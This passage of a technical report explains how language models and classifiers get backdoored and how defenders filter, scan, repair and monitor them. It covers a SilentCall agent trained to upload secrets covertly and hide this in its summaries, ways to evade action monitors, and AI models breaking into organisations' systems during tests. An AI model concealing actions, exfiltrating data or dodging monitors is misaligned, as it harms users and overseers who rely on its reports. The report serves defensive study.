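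The bank could use such a method only after finding some poison, perhaps while investigating a theft. It would then be a good way to search for other poisoned records from the same attack. It might miss a second attacker's records, which could resemble neither the confirmed poison nor the clean examples. The published tests all used pictures, so they don't show how the method would handle payments.

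### How good a filter has to be

If N poisoned documents reach a filter with recall r, it misses N × (1 − r) of them. To keep the number below k, the amount that the attack needs, the filter must satisfy

r > 1 − k/N

Suppose that 10,000 poisoned documents reach a filter and that 250 are enough for the attack to work, as they were for a simple gibberish backdoor. The filter must then catch more than 97.5% of them. If detectors worked as well on web text as on images, activation clustering, with its 97.8% recall on BadNets, would be just good enough, leaving 220 documents. Spectral signatures would leave 690 at its 93.1% recall on BadNets, and 8,790 at its 12.1% recall on Narcissus.

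An attacker can respond to a filter by planting more poisoned documents. Getting 250 past a filter with recall r takes 250 ÷ (1 − r) documents, which is about 11,400 at 97.8% recall and 25,000 at 99%. This adds to the attacker's work, especially if each document must also pass the ordinary quality filters. Someone posting web comments automatically might still plant that many, but a contractor with access to a few thousand records could not.

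Running several detectors in sequence helps less than it might appear. If spectral signatures and activation clustering made independent mistakes, both would miss only 0.15% of BadNets poison but about 80% of Narcissus poison. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, though, because both methods rely on the same hidden-layer activations.

A filter's false positive rate determines whether people can review everything it flags. At a rate of 1%, a filter wrongly flags ten million of a billion clean documents. Even if it also catches 9,750 of 10,000 poisoned documents, only about one flagged document in a thousand is poisoned. One person spending a minute on each would need more than 90 years of full-time work to check them all.

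A developer would have to discard all ten million unread. That may be acceptable for a web collection, because the usual filters already reject most pages. However, outlier detectors mostly flag unusual material, so the losses could fall heavily on small languages or specialist subjects. The bank can tolerate less of this loss, because its rarest frauds also look unusual and the screener has few other examples of them to learn from.

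### Rewriting the data

Some developers already use a language model to rewrite web pages in better prose before training. This might also remove poison that no one has detected, because the model tends to drop odd strings and replace strange answers with normal ones.

*Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) tested rewriting fine-tuning data for four open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. It used five backdoor attacks and counted an attack as successful when a triggered prompt got a harmful answer instead of a refusal. The best method also gives the rewriter the most similar examples from a collection of harmless ones.

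| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting guided by harmless examples | 30.7% |
| Three kinds of rewriting without examples | 40.2–42.9% |
| Filtering the finished model's output as it writes | 49.0% |
| Changing the training method to resist backdoors | 68.6% |

Guided rewriting adds little time. For one attack on the largest model, rewriting, training and testing together took 6.48 minutes, compared with 4.68 minutes without a defence and 33.67 minutes with output filtering. Guided rewriting also didn't reduce the models' average score on seven ordinary tests. But a backdoor that works 30.7% of the time is still serious, and the rate ranged from 16.5% to 44.6% between models. The paper proves that guided rewriting is more likely than unguided rewriting to produce harmless text, but the proof doesn't establish how much poison remains.

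Plain paraphrasing was much less useful against harmful examples without a trigger. When Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the largest model on 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, the share of harmful requests it obeyed rose from 2.1% to 72.0%. The share was 73.3% when they paraphrased the data first and 33.4% when they used guided rewriting.

To clean pretraining data, Graf and colleagues used a language model to rephrase web pages in the style of Wikipedia. They planted four kinds of poison in 257 to 310 pages each and measured how much of it survived. Answers made of random characters survived on 1.2% of pages, and word-for-word repetitions of an instruction on 1.0%. In documents meant to unlock harmful answers, the trigger survived 6.7% of the time, but the harmful content survived 70.0% of the time. Such a document may no longer plant the backdoor, but it could still teach the model to give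 harmful answers without the trigger.

Planted claims that one company was better than another survived paraphrasing on 65.3% of pages. Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, so it preserves false claims as well as true ones. Nearly half of the surviving claims had changed from a question-and-answer layout to ordinary prose, which could make them harder to filter out afterwards.

Rewriting would help the bank with the scam messages but not with its payments. Changing a payment's reference line could remove the wording that reveals a fraud, and it would not correct a false label entered by the contractor.

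No screening method can guarantee before training that a dataset is free of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that survived all 11 data-level defences tested against it, and recommends auditing the trained model as well.

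## Testing a finished model for backdoors

The usual way to test a model is to run it on sample cases and count the failures. Suppose the bank tries 3,000 randomly chosen payments and finds none. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of a run without failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. (For any large test without failures, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests.)

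That bound applies only to payments like those in the sample, and a fraudster can put the trigger in every payment they make. If the trigger is an amount that occurs in one payment in 100,000, a sample of 3,000 has about a 3% chance of including it. The bank would need about 300,000 payments for a 95% chance, and even then it would notice the backdoor only if a payment with the trigger was also fraudulent.

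Testers can look for a backdoor by trying to recover its trigger, examining the model's weights and internal calculations, or questioning the model and looking for suspicious patterns in its answers. The first two methods require the model's files, while the third can work through an ordinary interface.

### Recovering the trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that uses a model's tendency to memorise its training data. The tester needs the model's weights and tokenizer, but not its training data or a clean copy of the model.

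1. **Leak training text.** The tester gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. They do this 510 times, varying how the model picks its next word. A backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** A program groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
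3. **Rank the fragments.** The tester puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to make the model more certain of its next words and its normal answer less likely. The attention heads also draw little information from the trigger when they process the rest of the prompt. The scanner combines these signs into a score and keeps the ten best fragments.
4. **Try the best ten.** The tester adds each one to more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

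The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger produced a fixed hateful sentence, and the scanner flagged 36, a recall of 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner flagged five. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few clean models tested, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Most misses occurred because the search for repeated fragments didn't isolate the trigger or the ranking left it out of the top ten.

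The test conditions favoured the scanner. In the dataset for the hateful sentence, half of about 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents among billions of clean ones might leak much less.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say the method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. That is true of the leak but less true of the later steps, because they weighted the signs differently for the two behaviours and used a different final check for each. The bank would have to write its own check, such as testing whether a fragment makes the screener pass known frauds.

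The scanner doesn't always have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor. An attacker could make scanning harder by training the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

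In an independent test, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, ran the released scanner on four models with triggers, and it detected only two. The trigger worked every time on the other two, but they never leaked it. Their training had graded only their answers, as is common in fine-tuning, so it did less to teach them to reproduce prompts. Sun and colleagues caution that the training of these two models also differed from that of the detected models in other ways.

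Triggers that aren't fixed strings are even harder to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried a simpler form of the leak on a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output wouldn't have activated it. *Lethe* (2025) describes attacks that spread several trigger words across different parts of a prompt and work only when all are present.

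Microsoft's scanner also doesn't check model files for malicious code. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) recommends ordinary malware scanners for that.

### Trying candidates from a list

A tester who knows which behaviour to look for can try many possible triggers and see which ones produce it. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion weights. The backdoors make a model obey harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, answer in a negative tone, or speak badly of one famous person. The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean reference model.

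The simplest method inserted about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. Hughes and colleagues defined success differently for each behaviour. For harmful requests, for example, a judging model decided whether the answer complied. Across 28 combinations of model and attack, the real trigger ranked first in 14 and in the top three in 17.

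But the researchers had added the real trigger to the list, and they inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The experiment therefore shows how well a tester can recognise a trigger that is already on the list. Finding an unknown trigger is much harder. Testing the 24,000 candidates already takes 3.6 million prompts per model, and trying every ordered pair of those tokens would raise the number of candidates to 576 million.

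Some of the first-place rankings also mean little. In one safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, so the real trigger hardly stood out. In another model, so many other strings bypassed its refusals that the real trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that such a fragile model is suspicious anyway. Its fragility is a good reason not to deploy it, but doesn't show that anyone planted a backdoor.

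Methods that use the model's gradients to build a trigger step by step were also tried, but they never found the planted one. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are strings that get past a model's safety training in general, because the search rewards any string that produces the feared behaviour.

### Looking inside the model

To separate backdoors from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how a candidate changes the connection between the input and the weights that control refusal. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ the weights in its last layers and x the input. They calculate

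M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

M describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ, measures the strongest such effect. The test compares σ with and without the candidate:

ρ = σ(with candidate) ÷ σ(without candidate)

If σ falls from 5 to 1, ρ is 0.2, which suggests the candidate has largely bypassed the refusal mechanism. Keeping only candidates with ρ at or below 0.8 removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The method is promising, but its cut-off needs testing on new models because the paper gives 0.70 in its method section but uses 0.80 in its results.

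The same measurement also detected unintended triggers. Hughes and colleagues had trained one model to respond to various names for Joe Biden, but phrases naming Donald Trump or Barack Obama also activated the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. These phrases had ρ values between 0.14 and 0.22. A tester who recovers one trigger should therefore try related ones before judging how much damage the backdoor can do.

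Once a tester has examples with and without the trigger, it can be easy to detect the trigger from the model's internal values. *LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, studied models with 1 and 8 billion weights whose backdoors made them switch from English to French or German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal values into simpler components called features. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but switching those features off didn't necessarily stop the backdoor. Other features controlled the backdoor, and activating some of them made the model switch language without the trigger.

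Without such examples, the results are weaker. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to work backwards from a known bad action to a trigger based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. It succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An attacker who controls training can also reduce the traces a backdoor leaves. In another ToxScreen experiment, the attacker penalised the model whenever its internal values or outputs on clean prompts differed from those of an untouched copy. The negative-tone backdoor still activated about 68% of the time with the trigger and 3% of the time without it, excluding one model that the method ruined. But the penalty mostly prevented the refusal backdoor from forming, with an average success rate of 9%, compared with 39% in similar runs without the penalty.

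### Comparing a model with its base

*Localize-and-Detect* looks for poisoning that needs no special trigger. Suppose a contractor poisons the bank's customer assistant so that it recommends a certain company whenever it writes a product summary. The task activates the behaviour, so there is no unusual trigger string to find. The method compares the fine-tuned model with its base model, using only their outputs and the probabilities of the five most likely next tokens.

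1. **Find the tasks that changed most.** The tester has prompts for 141 tasks. For each prompt, the base model writes up to 64 tokens, and both models then predict every token of that text. The tester shortlists the three tasks on which their predictions differ most.
2. **Look for repeated content.** For each shortlisted task, both models write up to 90 answers. The tester flags the fine-tuned model if a word or phrase that the base model never uses appears in at least 60% of its answers, apart from words copied from the prompt.

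The comparison with the base model is essential. When Sun and colleagues left it out of the second step, the method flagged 28 of 30 clean models.

The method was tested on 108 poisoned versions each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each version was trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, which planted a name, place, animal, year or sentence in the answers to one task. The method identified the poisoned task in 56 of the Llama models (52%) and 61 of the Qwen models (56%).

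Those rates include many attacks that barely worked. In 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers on the target task, and the method identified the task in 45 (85%) of those models. That is reassuring about strong attacks, but a weaker attack that biased a third of a company's product summaries could still matter.

The method wrongly flagged one of the 30 clean models, because fine-tuning had taught that model to write "make sure" in most of its summaries. Sun and colleagues designed part of their filter after examining false alarms on those 30 models, so the false-alarm rate on new models could be higher. The method flagged one or two of 48 other models, depending on the random sampling.

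Several changes to the test made the method much weaker:

- When the list of tasks didn't include the poisoned one, the method passed 100 of the 108 Llama models as clean.
- When the tester reworded the instructions, the number of correct reports fell from 55 to 34, partly because the attacks themselves became weaker.
- When the clean training data covered 100 tasks instead of 20, correct reports fell from 8 of 12 to 1 of 12. Checking ten tasks instead of three brought the number back to 8.
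- When an attacker rotated the planted content among five aliases, no single phrase was common enough to raise an alarm.

Access to the weights didn't help much here. The method's first step put the poisoned task in the top three for 73 of the 108 Llama models, while a comparison of the final layer's internal values did so for only 25. Internal comparisons succeeded for all 108 when the tester also had clean models fine-tuned on the same tasks, but a customer rarely has those. The method looks for a telltale phrase, so it wouldn't suit the bank's fraud screener, which can only give one of two fixed answers.

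The table puts the three sets of results together. They come from different models and attacks, so the figures can't rank the detectors.

| Detector | Attacks tested | Access | Compromised models | Clean models | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fixed triggers for a hateful sentence or insecure code | Model files | Flagged 36 of 41 and 5 of 6 | Flagged 0 of 13 | Triggers that the model doesn't leak |
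| Hughes and colleagues, list of tokens | Four behaviours, several kinds of trigger | Model files, knowledge of the feared behaviour | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations | No comparable standout trigger, but no rate for whole models | Triggers missing from the list; models that are easy to jailbreak |
| Sun and colleagues | Planted content tied to a task | Outputs and token probabilities of the model and its base | Right task in 56 of 108 and 61 of 108 | Flagged 1 of 30 | Unlisted tasks; varied wording |

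Sun and colleagues also ran Microsoft's scanner on 18 of their poisoned models. It flagged none, because the models had no trigger to find. A clean result from one detector is therefore weak evidence against attacks it wasn't built to detect.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors showed that someone who controls training can plant backdoors that are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. In one of their constructions, the attacker adds a digital signature check to the model and keeps the private key. The backdoor activates only for inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to notice any difference. A tester who can examine the model's internals might still find the check.

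A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights. It applies to a simple type of model that combines randomly chosen features. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but picks the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern. Under the cryptographic assumption, no feasible computation can distinguish these numbers from truly random ones. This is a proof about particular models, not a demonstration on a modern chatbot, but it rules out a general test that would find every backdoor in every model.

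Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison data can't plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is too hard for a defender to learn. Every backdoor has a rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the rule reaches the model only through labelled examples, the model has to learn it from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor never forms.

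The defender's version is also about as accurate as the attacker's. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and responds to 4% of other inputs, a defender who repeats the procedure with fresh examples can expect an error rate of at most about 5%.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The secret rule affects only the labels. The attacker doesn't edit weights, manipulate the randomness or optimise the training inputs against a secret key.
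- The training examples come from the same kind of inputs on which the backdoor will later operate.
- The defender has the weights, knows the training procedure and sees everything the model receives when it runs. The backdoor can't consult an outside service.
- The defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including representative triggers.

That last assumption is the hardest to meet. Before an attack, the bank has no payments labelled "activates the backdoor" or "doesn't activate it". Kaneko's result removes a mathematical obstacle to reconstructing the rule, but it doesn't provide the labelled examples or a way to discover that a backdoor exists.

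Kaneko tested the argument on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one test, the secret rule depended on a single number in a sequence of 16. After training on 10,000 triggers and a matching set of other inputs, the attackers' models recognised the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defenders' models with 85% to 93%. With 100 triggers, neither side did much better than guessing. When the rule combined all 16 numbers with secret weights, both sides stayed at about 50% even with 10,000 triggers. The sequences were too short for full cryptographic security, so the experiment shows only that ordinary training fails on such rules, and the broader claim depends on the proof.

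Another experiment tested whether a defender could obtain the examples from the backdoored model. The backdoor required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. An existing trigger-recovery method suggested likely inputs, and the model's responses provided the labels. This worked as well as perfect labels for one or two strings. For three to eight strings, it usually needed about three times as many examples. For ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples. The recovery method was also given the exact sentence that the backdoor produced, which a real defender might not know.

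The result gives the bank more reason to worry about a model from a dishonest supplier than about a label poisoned by a contractor. A supplier who controls the weights or the training process might plant a cryptographically protected backdoor, which a contractor can't do with data labels alone. No test of the finished model could rule out such a backdoor.

### Why most alerts can be false

Like data filters, scans of whole models produce mostly false alerts when real cases are rare. Suppose a company scans 1,000 models, one of which is compromised, with a detector that has 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate. On average, the detector will correctly flag 0.9 compromised models and wrongly flag 0.02 × 999, or about 20, clean ones, so about one of roughly 21 alerts will be real.

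A second test can narrow these down if it makes different mistakes from the first. The table assumes that both tests have the same recall and false positive rate, and that the company counts a model as suspect only if both flag it.

| Tests | Compromised models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 0.90 | 19.98 | 4% |
| Two independent tests | 0.81 | 0.40 | 67% |
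| Two tests, the second repeating half of the first's false alarms | 0.81 | 9.99 | 8% |

The independence of the tests matters more than their number, because two detectors that both react to unusual fine-tuning will probably flag the same harmless models. A better follow-up than a second similar detector is to try a recovered trigger on new prompts, compare the results with those from a trusted base model, and ask whether the change in behavior would benefit an attacker.

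Requiring both tests to agree also lowers recall from 90% to 81%. The loss is much larger if the tests look for different attacks, so a clean result from Microsoft's scanner should not cancel an alert from *Localize-and-Detect*. The company can use the second result to decide which alerts to investigate first.

The assumed rate of one in 1,000 is an illustration, since nobody knows how many published models have backdoors. An alert is much more likely to be correct when there is already a reason for suspicion. If the bank's investigators thought there was a 20% chance that a contractor had tampered with the screener, an alert from the same detector would raise that chance to 92%.

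The 2% false positive rate is also hard to establish. A supplier would have to test about 150 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%. The clean models should resemble the customer's, because a detector that works well on ordinary chat models may wrongly flag many specialised ones.

### Removing a backdoor

The easiest repair to try is further training on clean data, but the experiments on agents showed that backdoors can survive it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that when Hubinger's team trained the *Sleeper Agents* models on adversarial inputs, the backdoors became harder to detect.

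Unlearning is more targeted. If the bank has recovered a trigger, it can add the trigger to known frauds, label them correctly and train the screener on them. It should also include variants of the trigger, so that related triggers stop working too.

Some methods are designed to make a model unlearn a backdoor whose trigger is unknown. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues plant additional backdoors with known triggers. They found that the model's internal values for the unknown backdoor and the planted ones become similar, so training the model to respond normally to the known triggers can also weaken the unknown backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also relies on internal mechanisms that planted and unknown backdoors share.

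Pruning removes parts of the network in the hope that the backdoor depends on fewer of them than the model's useful abilities do. Hughes and colleagues tested it on their backdoored models and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%. Removing half of the attention heads cut the average success rate of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, and removing half of another type of layer cut it to 7%. In both cases, the MMLU score fell to 43–45%, about three-quarters of its original level. Removing half of all individual weights cut the success rate to about 2%, but MMLU fell to about 30%.

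Pruning was even less useful against the negative-tone backdoors. Removing half the heads or layers reduced their success from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 58% to about 44%. With 90% removed, the measured success rate rose to 61–81%, but the models scored no better than chance on MMLU, so the bank couldn't use them. It isn't clear that the backdoor grew stronger, because the judging model may have classified some of the broken text as negative.

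Retraining from a point before the poisoning is the most dependable repair if the bank has found and removed the poisoned data and can trust the code and the base model. The bank can redo its own fine-tuning, but it would have to replace a poisoned base model.

After any repair, the bank should repeat both its ordinary tests and its search for triggers. Tests with the known trigger can confirm that it rarely works any more, but they can't rule out a trigger that the bank hasn't found.

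## Monitoring deployed systems and responding to a suspected compromise

A backdoor that gets through every test can still cause harm only by changing what the system does. The bank may be able to notice or block that change even if nobody finds the trigger. Its fraud screener only returns a verdict, so suppose the bank also runs an agent that investigates flagged payments. The agent looks up accounts, runs scripts on a company server and drafts emails to customers.

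Monitoring of deployed AI systems is still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), which draws on 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in 2025, found no trusted standards for this monitoring. One participant said it was unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly. Some organisations also fail to detect intrusions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during misconfigured tests, and that two of the organisations hadn't noticed when Anthropic contacted them.

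### What to record and compare

| What the bank records | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the model, prompts, chat template and agent settings | A file that somebody swapped or edited after approval | A backdoor that was already in the approved files |
| The data version behind each model version | Which models learned from a bad batch | The fact that the batch is bad |
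| Complete inputs, including the developer's instructions and the date | Injected instructions; a feature that several bad cases share | A trigger that looks ordinary, until someone knows which outputs were wrong |
| Outputs, matched later with customers' theft reports | Frauds the screener passed that have something in common | Thefts that nobody reports |
| Tool calls, with every argument and result | An upload to a new address; a command unrelated to the task | Harm done through normal-looking calls |
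| Permissions used | An agent reading files it has never needed before | Misuse of permissions it uses every day |
| Results on a fixed test set | A swapped model; poisoned retraining that affects ordinary cases | A backdoor whose trigger isn't in the test |

Comparing hashes takes the least effort of these checks. OWASP recommends comparing the weights with the approved version before deployment and at every update, and checking prompts and agent settings while the system runs. Attackers do tamper with settings. In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud got into about 323 JavaScript packages and added commands to the settings of coding agents and editors, which ran them when a user started a session or opened a folder. Replacing the model would not have removed those commands.

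The logs have to be stored where the agent can't write to them, or a compromised agent could erase the evidence. They will also contain customers' payments and messages, and Rao and colleagues list the conflict between monitoring and privacy as an unresolved barrier. The bank could limit how long it keeps full records and who can read them, but if it deletes those records too soon, it can't investigate a backdoor that has been active for months.

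A fixed test set helps detect change. Suppose the bank gives the agent the same 1,000 tasks every night. The score will vary because the agent's answers vary even when its input doesn't. If the agent usually completes 95% of the tasks, the standard deviation of the nightly score is at most √(0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. A one-point drop is therefore weak evidence of a change, but a three-point drop deserves an investigation. A backdoor present from the start causes no drop, because the baseline comes from the same compromised model. Some models can also detect that they are being tested.

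An operator with access to the weights can also monitor the model's internal activations. Matsuoka cites an experiment on models with planted backdoors in which simple classifiers detected almost perfectly when the model was about to misbehave, without any information about the trigger. An attacker might defeat such a classifier by training the backdoor to evade it.

### Checking an action before it runs

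Someone searching for a trigger has to consider every word, date or combination of circumstances that might activate the backdoor. A program that checks actions only has to decide whether the bank allows this agent to do this thing, whatever caused the agent to try it. Matsuoka breaks a data leak into conditions that must all hold:

leak = access to a secret AND trigger AND authority to act AND a route out AND someone to receive it

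The bank controls the agent's access, the agent's authority and the routes out of the bank's network. The bank can stop the leak by removing any one of them, even if it knows nothing about the trigger. The same controls limit prompt injection.

The check has to run in separate software that the model can't change, and every action has to go through it. If the check covers the agent's email tool but not its terminal, the agent can send the data from the terminal. According to Matsuoka, in the July breach of Hugging Face, the site's execution policies blocked the agents when they tried to use its automated build system to look for more credentials.

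| Control | What it would mean for the bank's agent | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Scripts run on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and that staff can wipe | Tasks that need live systems fail or need a special connection |
| Least privilege | The agent can read only the accounts in the current case, and can't change them | Someone has to set permissions for each kind of task and keep them current |
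| List of allowed actions | The agent can contact only named addresses and run only named commands | New but legitimate actions fail until someone adds them |
| Human approval | A member of staff confirms each email, data export or deletion | The agent waits, and staff get tired of confirming |

AgentWorm is an experimental attack in which one message infects an agent, which then passes it on to others. Matsuoka reports that a sandbox stopped the complete chain of infection in every test, while the most effective warning in the prompt only cut the attack's success rate from 65% to 37%. However, none of the 82 public configurations that the AgentWorm researchers could read had the sandbox switched on.

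Strict controls also prevent some legitimate work. CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text from determining what an agent does, completed 67% of the tasks in a standard test with its security guarantee in place. Undefended agents fail some tasks too, so the defence didn't cause all of the failures.

The staff time needed for human approval depends mostly on how often the agent has to ask for it. If the agent makes 2,000 calls a day and 2% need approval, staff get 40 requests. At three minutes each, that is two hours of work a day, though a request made in the evening may wait until morning. Reviewing every call would take 100 hours a day, and staff would soon approve requests without reading them.

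Action checks do little for the fraud screener, because a compromised screener does harm by labelling fraudulent payments "legitimate", a label it must be able to give to honest payments. The bank therefore needs other limits, such as a second check on large payments to new payees.

### An agent that hides what it did

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) show why an approver should read the command itself and not the agent's description of it. They built a backdoor into two open models with 4 and 8 billion weights. In their scenario, an attacker publishes a useful agent, and users gradually stop reviewing its commands and read only its summaries.

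The team used a language model to write conversations in which an assistant does software work through terminal commands. For training, they made a clean copy and a poisoned copy of each of 3,181 conversations. The clean copy was dated before a chosen year. The poisoned copy was dated in that year and contained one extra command, which uploaded the computer's environment settings (where programs often keep passwords and keys) to the attacker's storage. The assistant's later replies were identical in both copies, so the assistant never mentioned the upload.

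Fine-tuning took about half an hour on four processors. The agents issued the extra command in at least 99.6% of 1,000 test conversations when the date matched, and in at most 0.6% when the date was earlier. The command nearly always came alongside the one the user needed, and no reply mentioned it. When shown the same command and its result, the unmodified 4- and 8-billion-weight models mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time, so the agents had learned from the training examples not to mention it. An extra round of training with rewards made the attack no more reliable.

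The bank's nightly test could reveal this backdoor if it recorded tool calls and gave the agent the real date instead of a frozen one, which would never trigger the upload. With the real date, the upload would appear in the test as soon as the chosen year began.

To find out how many poisoned examples the attack needs, Pallakonda and colleagues trained the smaller model 161 times with different amounts of clean and poisoned data. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked in at least 90% of triggered conversations, which it did in 63 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when these made up almost half the data, but installation became common at about 1,000. Chance mattered a lot near the threshold. Four runs on the same data had almost the same training error, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

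The researchers conclude that success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. The threshold is clear, but they go too far in saying that success shows no steady trend with the share. The backdoor was installed in none of the 18 runs with the lowest shares (up to 15%) and in 17 of the 20 runs with shares of 55% to 65%, and the success rate dipped only once in between. Clean examples also helped to keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors rarely activated without the trigger, compared with 7 of 27 when there were fewer clean examples than poisoned ones.

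The figure of 750 applies to one model, one behaviour and one training recipe. In the earlier experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant a different backdoor.

### What the 100% detection rate measures

The team's monitor checks each command before it runs. A small classifier with 66 million weights, trained on 11,671 labelled tool calls, marks the command as safe, suspicious or critical. If the classifier marks it critical, a larger language model uses the conversation to judge whether the user's request justifies the command.

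| Monitor | Malicious calls caught | Clean calls flagged | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With a judge of 2 billion weights | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With a judge of 0.8 billion weights | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The researchers recommend the judge with 2 billion weights. The test had 10,007 cases, each a single terminal command. Of these, 6,826 were legitimate and varied widely, so the false positive rate of 1.73%, or about 118 commands, is reasonably informative. The other 3,181 were copies of the same malicious command in different conversations. The 100% detection rate therefore shows that the monitor consistently recognises one attack in many settings, but it is almost no evidence of how many kinds of attack the monitor would catch. Pallakonda and colleagues give no margin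 of error for that reason.

The smallest judge missed two malicious calls that the classifier had caught. In both cases, the user was asking about cloud-storage credentials, so a command that uploaded credentials looked relevant. Adding a weak judge made detection slightly worse than using no judge.

The average delay would probably be shorter in normal use. In the test, 42.9% of the calls went to the judge, but most of those were the planted attacks. With only legitimate calls, about 16% would go to the judge, and the average delay would be around 200 milliseconds. Each call sent to the judge would still wait more than a second.

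The team also tried three ways to find the backdoor before deployment. Alignment benchmarks, which test for things like truthfulness and bias, didn't distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. Making the models choose their words much more randomly than usual worked better. Poisoned models then produced the upload command in 2% to 4% of conversations without the trigger, while clean fine-tuned models never produced it in 12,000 trials. But the researchers recognised the command because they had planted it. The third method compared each model's weights with the originals, and the weights of poisoned models had changed more than those of clean models trained the same way. A buyer can't easily make that comparison without the supplier's training recipe, and the researchers had only one clean model of each size.

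### A million harmless calls

At a false positive rate of 1.73%, a million clean calls produce 17,300 false alerts. Reviewing each for two minutes would take one person about 14 weeks of full-time work. If there were also ten malicious calls and the monitor caught them all, about one alert in 1,700 would be real.

False alerts also interrupt work if the monitor blocks the calls it flags. A task that takes 20 calls has about a 30% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.9827²⁰), assuming the errors are independent.

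The bank can reduce the number of alerts to review by grouping identical commands. The classifier's 1,116 false alarms in the test came from only 544 different commands. Staff could then look first at commands that send data to a new address, read passwords or change startup settings. When they exempt a harmless command, the exemption should cover only its exact arguments and destination, since exempting all uploads would let an attacker upload data without raising an alert.

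The judge's explanations and confidence scores are a poor guide to which alerts matter. One judge correctly blocked a call, but its explanation named a destination that wasn't in the call. It also gave equally good decisions confidence scores of 0 and 0.95. Raising the classifier's alarm threshold is also risky, because the classifier scored one harmless call higher than any malicious one, and a threshold of 0.999 would have missed every attack.

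Requiring both judges to flag a call before raising an alert looks more promising. The two open judges mostly flagged different harmless calls, so this rule would remove many false alerts, but it would also miss the two attacks that the smaller judge missed.

An attacker who knows about the monitor can adapt to it. They could send data through a service the company already uses, spread the theft over several innocent-looking commands, or activate the backdoor only when the user's task makes the activity look normal. They could also plant text in the conversation to influence the judge's verdict. Matsuoka cites a study in which attackers who adapted beat most of 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection more than 90% of the time, although attack success against many of those defences was originally reported as near zero. The attack in *SilentCall* was not adapted to evade the monitor,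 so the monitor's detection rate is a best case. A fixed list of allowed addresses is harder to get around, because text in the conversation cannot change it.

### Working through a suspected compromise

Suppose the monitor blocks the bank's agent from uploading a file to an address nobody recognises. The team doesn't yet know whether a backdoor or an injected instruction caused the attempt, or whether the block was a false alarm.

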